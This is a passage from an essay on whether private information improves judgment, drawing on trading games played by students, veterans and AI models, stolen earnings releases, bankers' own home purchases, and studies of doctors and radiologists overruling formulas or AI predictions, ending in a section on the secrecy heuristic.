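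Even the veterans were wrong more than a third of the time. They did much better on bonds (71% right) than on shares (56%). The students also did better on bonds (56%) than on shares (48%). This suggests the front page was a weaker guide to share prices than to bond prices. Signs of a strong economy usually push bond prices down, because investors expect higher interest rates. The same news can push shares up, because companies will earn more, or down, because of the higher rates. Yet the students placed 40% more trades in shares than in bonds.

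Elm Wealth reports that a few simple rules, such as betting against bonds when most of the news pointed to a stronger economy or higher inflation, would have been right about 60% of the time. But with only 15 days of data, it is easy to find rules that work in hindsight. The headlines may also have revealed some of the market's moves. Journalists tend to call a mixed employment report "weak" if bond prices rose after it came out, so an experienced reader could sometimes infer the move from the wording.

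### How much to bet

The students' most obvious mistake was betting too much. Suppose a bet has an average return of $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a player bets $L$ times their money. Over many bets, the money grows at a rate of about

$$g = L\mu-\frac{L^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

per bet. The first term is the average gain, which rises in proportion to the size of the bet. The second is the cost of large swings, which rises with the square of the size. Swings are costly because someone who loses half their money must then double what is left to get back to where they started. Growth is fastest when $L=\mu/\sigma^2$, a rule known as the Kelly criterion, and it falls to zero at twice that size.

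Suppose shares move up or down by 1.75% on a typical day in the game, and a player guesses the direction correctly 55% of the time. A player who bets all their money then gains an average of 0.175% per bet.

| Size of bet, as a multiple of the player's money | Approximate growth per bet |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5.7 (the best size) | +0.5% |
| 11.4 | 0% |
| 13 (the students' average for shares) | −0.3% |
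| 20 | −2.6% |

So even students who were right 55% of the time would have gradually lost money by betting the average amount. Someone who was right only 51.5% of the time should have bet less than twice their money.

Overbetting has the same effect as overconfidence in a probability forecast. In the coup example, a forecast 23 points too high scored as badly as one 23 points too low. Similarly, betting twice the best amount is no better than not betting, and anyone who bets more than that would be better off without the information.

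Elm Wealth calculates that if the students had made the same guesses but always bet six times their money on shares and eight times on bonds, their average gain would have been 10%. None would have gone bust, and 4% would have lost more than half their stake, compared with 28% in the actual game.

The students also failed to bet more when they were more likely to be right. On 8 of the 30 opportunities, about two-thirds of their bets were correct, but those bets were no larger than the others. The veterans varied the size of their bets much more, and Elm Wealth presumes they bet heavily when they felt confident.

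The veterans gained 130% on average, and the firm attributes most of their advantage over the students to better bet sizing. But the two averages aren't comparable, because the students could not take home more than double their stake, while one veteran multiplied the starting money by 5.6. With the same limit, the veterans would have gained roughly 60% on average. A sensible fixed bet size would have raised the students' average from 3% to only 10%. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from the veterans' better guesses and their sense of which guesses to trust.

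The stakes were small, and the students were playing with money they had just been given, so some may have gambled for fun in a way they wouldn't with their savings. People who played on the firm's website for no money did even worse, and 36% of the first 1,500 or so went bust.

### AI models play the same game

In *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, Bell, Haghani and White (2026) repeated the experiment for the same firm with AI models. Each model read the text of the 15 front pages and played ten rounds, starting with an imaginary $1 million. The researchers told it to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor whose entire savings were at stake.

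Bell and colleagues began with cheaper or standard versions: Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. They then tried Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to high. Finally, they had the models read a book on bet sizing before playing. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these. The table shows how often each model guessed the direction correctly and how much money it ended with, on average.

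| Model | Base version | High reasoning | After reading the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 60.7%, $2.59 million | 67.9%, $3.34 million | 65.3%, $1.37 million |
| ChatGPT | 54.3%, $1.47 million | 62.6%, $2.76 million | 61.5%, $1.20 million |
| Gemini | 42.3%, $0.49 million | 55.3%, $0.53 million | 57.9%, $1.30 million |
| Grok | 48.8%, $0.97 million | Not available | 46.8%, $1.12 million |

With high reasoning, Gemini was right more often than not and still lost almost half its money. Its average daily gain was 8.3%, which sounds excellent, but its daily results had a standard deviation of 53.3%. The formula gives a growth rate of

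$$0.083-\frac{0.533^2}{2}\approx-0.06$$

or a loss of about 6% a day. To see how an average gain can produce a loss, imagine one day when Gemini gains 61.6% and another when it loses 45%. The average of the two is a gain of 8.3%, and they have the right spread. But $100 becomes $161.60 after the first day and $88.88 after the second. Fifteen days at this rate would leave about 40% of the starting money, and Gemini actually finished with 53%.

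The same formula implies that Gemini's money would have grown by about 1.2% a day if it had made every bet about 29% as large. Something close to this happened after it read the book, when its average bet on shares fell from 14.6 times its money to 3.3 times. Its accuracy barely changed, and it made a profit of 30%.

Claude and ChatGPT had less to gain from the book, because they were already making money. They ended up with less money than before but took much less risk. Claude's standard deviation fell from 19.5% to 4.8% a day. Bell and colleagues thought both models might now be betting too little, even for a cautious investor.

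All four models explained the Kelly criterion well when Bell and colleagues asked them to bet on a biased coin, but they did not apply it to shares and bonds until they had read the book. A model or a person can evidently explain a rule for weighing evidence without recognising when to use it.

The accuracy figures are less reliable than the arithmetic of bet sizing. Every round used the same 15 days, and a model that makes nearly the same bets ten times provides little more evidence than one that makes them once. The models' training data probably also included accounts of these days. Bell and colleagues told the models not to use market data and checked the written reasoning of every model except Grok, but a model could use a memorized market reaction to a famous event without mentioning it. The more capable versions may have been more accurate partly because they had memorized more. The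 firm also had an interest in showing that bet sizing matters, because it manages investments and its own people wrote the book that helped the models.

### The stolen earnings releases

A criminal scheme provides a much larger test, with real money. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into the computers of the three largest newswires, which distribute companies' press releases. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2016) alleged in a court complaint that the hackers stole more than 100,000 releases before publication, and that traders who used them made over $100 million.

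Companies usually sent their earnings figures to a newswire several hours before publishing them. The traders bought or sold in the afternoon, the company published its results after the market closed, and the traders took their profit the next day. Slides by Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2026), *Price Revelation from Insider Trades*, give the example of Edwards Lifesciences, a medical company whose shares traded at roughly $82 to $86 on the day of the theft in April 2013 and closed at $64.60 the next day.

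The stolen information was good enough to affect prices. In *Price revelation from insider trading*, Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022) compared companies whose releases the hackers could read with companies whose releases they could not. They could do this because the hackers gained and lost access to different newswires at different times. The hackers' trading caused 15% more of the earnings news to reach share prices before publication.

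However, someone who knows a company's earnings may still not know what its share price will do. Xie (2020), in *The signal quality of earnings announcements*, examined which of the releases the traders chose to use. If they could tell how far each price would move, they should have concentrated on the biggest moves. After allowing for how easy the shares were to trade, Xie found that only 31% of their trades were in the top or bottom tenth of price changes, compared with the 20% expected from random choices.

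*Knowing the Future Isn't That Helpful* (Levine, 2019) quotes more figures from a draft of Xie's paper. The shares the traders chose moved by 5.15% on average, up or down, while those in the two extreme tenths moved by 11.3%. The price depends on how the results compare with what investors expected and on how they interpret the rest of the announcement. For example, a company may earn more than expected but sell less, and investors may care more about the sales.

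Xie estimated the signal-to-noise ratio in the releases at 0.4, meaning that traders could predict less than half of the price change. An earlier version of the abstract gave 0.6, so the exact figure depends on the details of the model.

This estimate counts the traders' mistakes as weakness in the information, which is fair only if the traders were good at interpreting it. Xie describes them as sophisticated investors, some of them former hedge fund managers. But in an earlier draft of their study, Akey and colleagues (2019) wrote that most were ordinary investors from the hackers' families and social circles. The SEC complaint names people of both kinds, including a Moscow fund manager and a group of relatives and business associates centred on a man in the US state of Georgia. More skilled investors might have identified more of the big price moves. The traders may also have deliberately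 avoided some of the biggest moves, because trading just before a dramatic announcement attracts attention.

Researchers also know only about trades that investigators found. More than 100 people may have bought the stolen releases, so some of the releases that Xie counts as passed over may have led to trades that nobody detected. Prosecutors may also have concentrated on the cases that were easiest to prove. If those were the most profitable ones, the 31% overstates how well the traders chose.

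The traders could not tell which prices would move most, but they had some idea of which announcements were ambiguous, and they handled their uncertainty better than Elm Wealth's students did. According to the draft that Levine quotes, they used 1,029 releases and passed over 10,100. They were 40% more likely to trade when a company's earnings and sales both beat expectations or both fell short, and they avoided companies on which professional analysts disagreed. Akey and colleagues found that the traders also preferred announcements in which the figures and the wording pointed the same way.

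They could also do this hundreds of times. Someone who is right 60% of the time and bets the same amount each time has about a one in ten chance of losing more bets than they win over 30 bets. Over 1,000 independent bets, the chance is practically zero. A soldier who knows the date of an air strike may need only one bet, but a trader with less decisive information needs many small ones.

### Bankers and their own homes

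The American housing crash seems to show insiders failing on a much larger scale. In the years before it, banks bundled mortgages and sold investors the right to the repayments, which is called securitization. The people who priced these bundles had better information about the mortgage market than most homeowners. House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people concluded that the bankers must have known what was coming and kept selling because they were paid to.

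In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used what bankers did with their own homes to infer what they believed, because bonuses gave bankers a reason to sell at work whatever they believed. They sampled 400 people, mostly middle managers, from the attendance list of a 2006 securitization conference and traced their property dealings in public records. For comparison, they chose 400 financial analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

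Managers who expected a crash should have sold homes in 2004 to 2006, or at least avoided buying more. But in 2005 the managers bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12 per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The gap with the analysts was statistically significant after adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, but the gap with the lawyers was not. The managers were also no quicker to sell during the boom.

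Cheng and colleagues then compared each person's results with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000 and never trading. All three groups would have earned more by not trading, but trading cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did worse than those at firms that bought them. People at the firms whose shares fell most in the crisis did worse with their own homes than people at the firms whose shares fell least.

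This is strong evidence that the typical manager didn't privately expect a general housing crash. A few managers could still have expected one without changing the average much. Some may have known that loans to risky borrowers were bad without expecting prices to fall in their own, richer neighbourhoods. Others may have protected themselves with other investments, although betting against house prices was difficult at the time. The evidence also doesn't show that the managers ignored clear warnings. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who reasoned perfectly from the managers' information might not have recognised the bubble.

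In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng and colleagues (2012) also looked at lawyers who specialised in property, and found that they did significantly better with their homes than either the managers or other lawyers. These lawyers knew the housing market but did not trade in mortgages. If they could see reasons for caution, the managers may have been too optimistic rather than short of evidence. But the managers' incomes had risen sharply during the boom, and people who receive large bonuses often buy larger houses whatever they think of the market.

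That version also found no significant difference in overall results between the managers and the two original comparison groups, so the safer conclusion is that the managers did no better, rather than that they did worse. The biggest limitation is that the evidence comes from a single crash. If prices had kept rising for another five years, the same purchases would have looked well informed.

### Knowing more than other traders

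Traders often have to predict what other people will think, and private information can make that harder. The economists Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber studied this problem in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They asked one group to forecast companies' earnings from past figures. A second group learned the actual earnings and then traded assets whose value depended on what the first group had forecast. The actual earnings did not affect that value, so the traders should have ignored them.

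Participants who knew the true earnings could not ignore them when estimating the first group's forecasts. Their estimates leaned towards the true earnings, as though people without the answer should have known it. The error was about half as large when they traded in a market as when they judged individually. In preliminary follow-up experiments, Camerer auctioned the same kind of information, and the results suggested that people will choose to acquire it even when it harms their judgment.

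Good's theorem assumes that anyone can ignore evidence that doesn't help. The curse of knowledge breaks this assumption, because someone who has learned an answer cannot go back to not knowing it. The people who read the stolen earnings releases may have had a similar problem. To predict how a share price would react, they had to judge how surprised other investors would be by results they themselves had already seen.

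In other markets, traders can lose money even when their information makes their estimates more accurate. Jürgen Huber, Michael Kirchler and Matthias Sutter showed this in laboratory markets (*Is More Information Always Better?*, 2008). Traders at each level of information knew everything that those at lower levels knew, plus something more. The best-informed traders made the most money. But over a wide range, from no information to slightly more than average, knowing more did not raise returns.

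Suppose a share pays $1 for each of two coins that lands heads. Ann knows only that the first coin landed heads, so she values the share at $1.50. Ben knows how both coins landed. If the second landed tails, the share is worth $1, and Ben offers to sell it for $1.25. Ann thinks this is a bargain, buys it and loses 25 cents. If the second landed heads, the share is worth $2, and Ben offers to buy it for $1.75. Ann sells and again loses 25 cents.

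Ann's estimate has half the average squared error of an estimate by someone who knows nothing. But her information makes her confident enough to trade against someone who knows more, and she loses money that an uninformed person who stayed out of the market would have kept. She could avoid the loss by treating Ben's offer to trade as evidence about the second coin.

### Which failures come from the information?

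Overbetting is clearly a misuse of information. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed after it read about bet sizing, but it went from losing nearly half its money to making a profit. The curse of knowledge is also a misuse of information, because the informed traders would have done better by ignoring what they knew.

Both weak information and poor use of it seem to limit guesses about how markets will react to news. The veterans and the best AI models apparently learned more from the front pages than the students did, but even the most accurate model was wrong almost a third of the time, so much of the limit seems to come from the news itself. The stolen releases probably had the same weakness, since they revealed earnings exactly but were an uncertain guide to the next day's price. It is unclear how much better expert readers could have done with them. The housing study doesn't show whether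 the securitization managers had weak information or used it badly, because nobody gave the same information to another group for comparison.

Ann lost money for a different reason. Her information was sound and she valued the share correctly given what she knew, but she was trading against someone who knew more. An intelligence analyst or a doctor who knew half the relevant facts would usually judge better than one who knew none, because no better-informed opponent profits from their estimates. Trading results may therefore understate how useful partial information is to people who only want to be accurate.

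## Does private knowledge justify overruling a rule? Evidence from medicine

Medicine is a useful field for measuring what private information adds to someone's judgment. For many medical decisions, a formula, or now an AI model, makes a prediction from a fixed list of facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The doctor has those facts and others, such as how ill the patient looks. When the doctor's judgment differs from the prediction, the hospital has to decide which to follow.

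### The broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard argument for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now overrule the formula. It is sound, but it leaves out broken legs because they are so rare.

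Psychologists now use "broken leg" for any rare fact that a formula omits and that nearly settles the question. A real broken leg is also easy to verify. Many of clinicians' reasons for overruling a formula are much weaker, such as an impression that a patient is unusually determined to recover.

Some clinicians wanted a much broader right to overrule. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it is a fallacy to say that any one of them has an 80% chance of doing so. He thought each was either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and that someone who knew all the causes could say which. Meehl agreed that every case is unique. But nobody knows all the causes, and pretending to know them can make predictions worse. Predicting 80% for every delinquent gives a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. Someone who always claims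 certainty has a Brier score equal to their error rate, so they would have to be right more than 84% of the time to do better.

### How strong the private fact must be

If a doctor has to answer yes or no, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling a formula makes sense only when a private fact brings the probability that the formula is right below 50%. If the formula gives its answer a 90% probability, the odds are 9 to 1, so the fact must be more than nine times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. At 60%, a ratio just over 1.5 is enough. Weak private evidence can therefore justify overruling a formula when its probability is close to 50%, but not when the probability is high and the formula's past probabilities have proved accurate.

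A doctor who overrules a formula too often can easily cancel the benefit of overruling it correctly. Suppose the formula is right about 800 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of its 200 mistakes involve a broken leg that the doctor notices. A doctor who overrules it only in those 20 cases gets 820 right. If the doctor also overrules it in other cases, on hunches that contain no information, most of these changes will replace a right answer with a wrong one, because the formula is right about 82% of the remaining patients.

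| Extra overrulings, based on hunches | Patients judged correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 820 |
| 32 | 800 |
| 100 | 757 |
| 200 | 693 |

So 32 hunches are enough to cancel the benefit of 20 perfect corrections. The doctor may not notice, because about six of those hunches will be right by luck.

Adjusting the formula's probability is safer than replacing its answer, as long as the doctor doesn't move it too far or in the wrong direction.

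### What a patient's history adds

Radiologists and other specialists often know something about a patient's symptoms and medical history when they read a test. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 articles in which the same people read the same kind of test both with and without this information. Few studies of intelligence analysts isolate the effect of extra information this well.

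Eleven of the articles measured accuracy by the "area under the curve" (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The other five reported only sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the reader identifies as ill, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the reader identifies as healthy.

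Clinical information improved accuracy overall and did not significantly reduce it in any article. The benefit was smaller in the ten articles that used real clinical information than in the six that used plausible but invented information. Real histories may be vaguer or less relevant than the ones researchers make up.

The improvement from having clinical information can be modest. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 study by Tudor in which five experienced radiologists read a set of X-rays without clinical information, then read them again with it five months later. Their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. Because the informed reading always came second, practice or memory may explain some of the gain.

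*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies and also found greater accuracy and confidence. But according to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, some studies have found that a history biases radiologists and leads them to report more diseases that aren't there. One possible reason is anchoring, in which the radiologist stays too close to the diagnosis the history first suggested.

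### Counting the history twice

Knowing a patient's history can make a radiologist's reading of a scan more accurate without anyone learning more about the patient. The doctor who ordered the scan usually knows the history already and will combine it with the radiologist's report. If the report also takes the history into account, the doctor may count the history twice.

Suppose that 10% of patients like this one have a tumour, that the patient's history triples the odds, and that the scan, considered separately, quadruples them. The probability of a tumour is then 57%. If the radiologist's report is already based on both the history and the scan, and the doctor adjusts for the history again, the doctor will arrive at 80%.

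*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) shows how this problem can mislead researchers too. Readers interpreted ultrasound scans of women with breast symptoms, with or without seeing the women's earlier mammograms. Judged alone, the ultrasound readings had an AUC 4.6% higher when readers could see the mammograms. The difference became much smaller when the researchers combined each ultrasound reading with the mammogram result. Much of the apparent gain had come from the mammograms, which a doctor would have used anyway.

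The studies that Loy and Irwig reviewed measured the accuracy of test readings. They are good evidence that readers can use a patient's history, but weaker evidence that showing it to them improves the final diagnosis, because the doctor who receives the reading may count the history again. If the radiologist makes the final diagnosis, the history isn't counted twice, so a more accurate reading means a more accurate diagnosis.

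### Clinicians against formulas

Private facts help people interpret a test, but clinicians who have such facts seldom predict better than a formula. Grove and Meehl (1996) recount in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that about 20 studies had compared clinicians with formulas by 1954. Both had used the same information, and Meehl found no clear case in which the clinicians predicted better. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer also reviewed studies in which the clinicians had information that the formula lacked, such as interviews, and still found no evidence that they did better.

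In the best-known meta-analysis, published in 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. In many studies the two were about equally good, but Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* records Meehl's later summary that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinicians. Grove and Meehl attributed these exceptions partly to chance and partly to clinicians having had more data than the formula, so extra information may have helped in a few cases.

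Private knowledge from interviews did not usually help. In the 2000 meta-analysis, clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the available data included a clinical interview. This counts against letting clinicians overrule formulas because of what they learn by talking to patients. The dilution effect could explain the result, since an interview supplies many vivid details that have little to do with the outcome. However, the comparison is between different studies, and those with interviews may have differed from the rest in other ways.

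*Making decisions from an interview* (2000) suggests that interviewers notice useful things but combine them badly. The paper used a large database of structured interviews and later outcomes. A formula that combined interviewers' ratings of separate qualities predicted the outcome better than people's overall judgments did. Using the formula and the overall judgment together was more accurate still, so the overall judgment contained something the separate ratings had missed.

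Most of this research compares a clinician alone with a formula alone. It shows that hospitals shouldn't replace a good formula with clinicians' impressions, but not whether a clinician who normally follows the formula could improve on it by occasionally overruling it.

### Feeling sure is a poor reason to overrule

To overrule a formula only when it is wrong, doctors need to recognise those cases, and their own confidence may help them very little. In a 2013 study, Ashley Meyer and colleagues asked 118 American general internists to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors first read the patient's history and then received the physical examination and test results in stages, giving possible diagnoses and their confidence at each stage.

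In one study, doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly, but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only slightly, from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If these doctors had overruled a formula whenever they felt at least moderately sure, they would have overruled it in many cases they had misdiagnosed.

The doctors had some sense of the difficulty, since they asked for more reference materials on the harder cases. But the more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they requested, so misplaced confidence could also stop them from finding their mistakes. There were only two harder cases, so the size of the gap may depend on something peculiar to them, and a rating of 6.4 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean a 64% chance of being right.

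A later study, *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, found a smaller mismatch. Interns' accuracy fell from 65% on easy cases to 40% on difficult ones, while their confidence fell from 6.3 to 5.4. On easy cases, confidence explained 6% of the variation in accuracy among interns who got no feedback, and 22% among those who got the more helpful of two kinds of feedback. On difficult cases, it explained only 1% or 2%, with or without feedback.

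### Radiologists with histories and AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when doctors have both an AI model's prediction and facts that the model lacks. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with the patient's history, some with the model's predictions, and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

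The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays but did not use patients' histories, which can matter a great deal. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while no cough makes cancer more likely.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Seeing the history reduced the average gap between a radiologist's stated probability and the specialists' average by 4.0%, which is less than 0.01 off a gap of about 0.22. The specialists had seen the histories too, so some of the improvement may mean only that people with the same information agree more often. The results were similar under several other definitions of the right answer, including one based on the other participants' opinions.

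Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. It did move their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent but fell when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two sources:

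$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b\,\log(\text{likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction}) + d\,\log(\text{odds from the radiologist's own reading})$$

An ideal reasoner gives both sources their full weight, so $b$ and $d$ both equal 1. The radiologists gave their own readings a weight of 0.88 but gave the AI's predictions a weight of only 0.26. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10 would have multiplied them by about 1.8.

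Underweighting the AI's prediction would waste some of its value, but would not by itself make anyone's decisions worse. The harm came from radiologists also acting as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, when the two overlapped because both relied on the same X-ray. When the AI put the chance of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw its prediction raised their estimates on average. A correct calculation would have accounted for what they had already seen on the X-ray, and lowered the estimates.

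The best possible combination of human and AI judgments had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, so the radiologists had some useful information that the AI lacked. But given how they actually used the predictions, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction. It should seldom show a radiologist the prediction and let them make the final decision, unless training can correct these mistakes.

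The AI in the experiment dates from 2019. With a better one, radiologists would have less to add from the X-ray itself, but they could still contribute what they knew from the patient's history, unless the AI had that too.

### A test for private knowledge

Doctors can be less accurate than a formula and still know something useful that it leaves out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for such knowledge and applies it to doctors' decisions to admit or discharge 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract.

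The usual formula for this decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, such as pulse, blood pressure and two blood tests. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Alur and colleagues counted admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and sending a patient home as a mistake if the patient died or was readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

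| Who decides | Patients admitted | Decisions that were correct | Patients with bad outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

No hospital would want the last rule, even though it is the most accurate overall, because it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who need care. The rule that admits everyone with a score above 1 is a fairer comparison. Applied to all these patients, it would avoid roughly 190 unnecessary admissions but send home about 15 more patients who had a bad outcome. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a serious bleed than to admit someone unnecessarily.

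The test asks a different question. If the doctors know nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, then among patients with the same nine facts, a doctor's decision should reveal nothing more about the outcome. Writing $X$ for the facts, $Y$ for the outcome and $\hat Y$ for the doctor's decision, this means that $Y$ and $\hat Y$ are independent once $X$ is known:

$$Y \perp \hat Y \mid X$$

To check this, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine facts. For each pair, they tossed a simulated coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients. Then they counted the mistakes. They repeated this process 1,000 times. If the doctors had no extra knowledge, the swapped decisions should have been about as accurate as the real ones.

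Most swaps made no difference, because the doctors had admitted both patients or both had the same outcome. Among 1,000 identical pairs, a swap would have changed the number of mistakes in only 44. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome and sent the other home, and in the other two they had done the reverse. Chance would produce an even split on average, and none of the 1,000 rounds of swapping matched the doctors' real record.

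The doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include this, and a hospital's records may not either. But the test can't show what the doctors knew. It would give the same result if they had used something already in the records that a better formula could include. It shows only that the doctors used some information beyond those nine facts.

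Admitting a patient may also have made a "bad outcome" more likely to appear in the data, because a patient who goes home can't have an urgent procedure on the ward that night. This is less of a problem because a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and because having to come back within 30 days also counted as a bad outcome. Some of the 42-to-2 advantage could still come from this effect.

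### Deciding whose judgment to use

Even if a profession has useful private knowledge, many of its members may be bad at deciding when to overrule a rule. Bail judges in the United States often see an algorithm's risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant, and can overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrulings were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court would therefore make better decisions if it let only the best judges overrule the algorithm than if it let all or none of them do so.

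Hospitals can use past results to decide when a doctor's opinion is worth adding. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, propose grouping patients who look the same to every formula the hospital could realistically use. If $F$ is the set of those formulas, a group $S$ qualifies when

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in } F$$

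where $\alpha$ is a small number. In other words, within the group, none of the formulas' predictions rise and fall with the outcome by more than a trivial amount. If the doctors' decisions still do, the hospital should take them into account for patients in that group. Otherwise it can rely on the formula.

Grouping only patients with identical facts would split 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. The data were enough to show that doctors added something on average, but the groups were too small to show which patients they helped with. Alur and colleagues used a set of simple decision trees as the possible formulas, which reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups. Doctors' decisions also remained informative at most levels of the Glasgow-Blatchford score, including scores from 6 to 11, where the standard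 advice is already to admit the patient.

This method treats the doctor's judgment as another input to the prediction, as the interview study did, and doesn't give the doctor a general right to overrule the formula. It works for knowledge that doctors use often enough to leave a pattern in past cases. It can't establish the value of a fact as rare as Meehl's broken leg, because there may be no earlier patient with one. A hospital could let doctors overrule the formula for such facts, but require them to record each fact before doing so, so that a colleague can check it and later count how often the doctor was right.

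## Does secrecy itself distort judgment?

An analyst often can't show a secret report to anyone and may not know who supplied it. Secrecy might therefore change how much people trust a report, how they read later evidence and whether they listen to anyone else. It can also prevent anyone from seeing all the relevant facts. To separate these effects from the value of the report, researchers have to keep the contents the same and vary only the secrecy.

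### The same memo with a different label

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on secrecy and judgment in US foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

Their article *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* in The New York Times describes two more tests. Participants read two real government papers from 1995 that disagreed about whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers picked one at random to describe as formerly classified. Most people thought that paper was more accurate and better reasoned. Other participants read a 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had been secret rated it as more useful, important and accurate, and thought the officials who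 relied on it had acted more wisely.

The effect was small in Richey (2013), *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, where the average quality rating was 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, on a scale from 1 to 11. These ratings can't be converted into forecasts, but suppose the secrecy label led a reader of the coup report to treat its likelihood ratio as 4 instead of 3. The forecast would rise from 43% to 50%, and the expected Brier score would worsen only from 0.245 to 0.250. If the effect is about this size, it explains very little of the gap between the analysts' classified market and Good Judgment's volunteers.

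These people also may not have made a mistake. Travers and colleagues acknowledge that secret information is sometimes better, especially in competitive settings. Commenters on Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* added that officials may write more frankly in secret papers and can draw on more sources. Someone who can't check a memo has to rely on cues, and secrecy may be a reasonable one.

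Governments don't use secrecy labels to indicate accuracy. The United States classifies a document by how much damage its release could do, so a true report and a false one from the same informant may get the same label. A former intelligence officer wrote in The American Conservative that officials tend to treat classified information as reliable and complete, even though reports from clandestine sources are often considerably worse than those in newspapers.

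The secrecy label causes errors when people have better evidence of a report's quality but still give weight to the label. If 70% of an agency's secret reports are accurate, a reader who knows only that a report is secret should give it a 70% chance of being accurate. If the reader then learns that this informant was right in only 40 of 100 earlier reports, the chance is about 40%, and the label adds almost no information. Because the experiments asked people to judge documents rather than informants with known records, they show that people use the label but not that they rely on it too much.

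Few researchers have repeated these experiments, which tested ordinary people rather than professional analysts. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) provides some related evidence from two national survey experiments on selective disclosure of foreign policy secrets. It argues that statements from unnamed officials can raise public support for using force because people infer that the policy will succeed.

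### Evidence that people can't put aside

Agencies sometimes withdraw a secret report because they no longer trust its source. Anyone who has read it should then judge as if they had not. Judges are supposed to do the same with inadmissible evidence, which they often have to hear before they can exclude it.

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested 265 American judges with short written cases, which included inadmissible evidence for some judges but not for others. In one case, judges set damages for the pain and suffering of a teacher who had lost an arm in a road accident. Some also learned how much the teacher had demanded in settlement talks and were reminded that this was inadmissible. For the contract and assault cases below, the last column covers only judges who had ruled the evidence inadmissible. The confession figures come from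 *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (Bauer, 2011).

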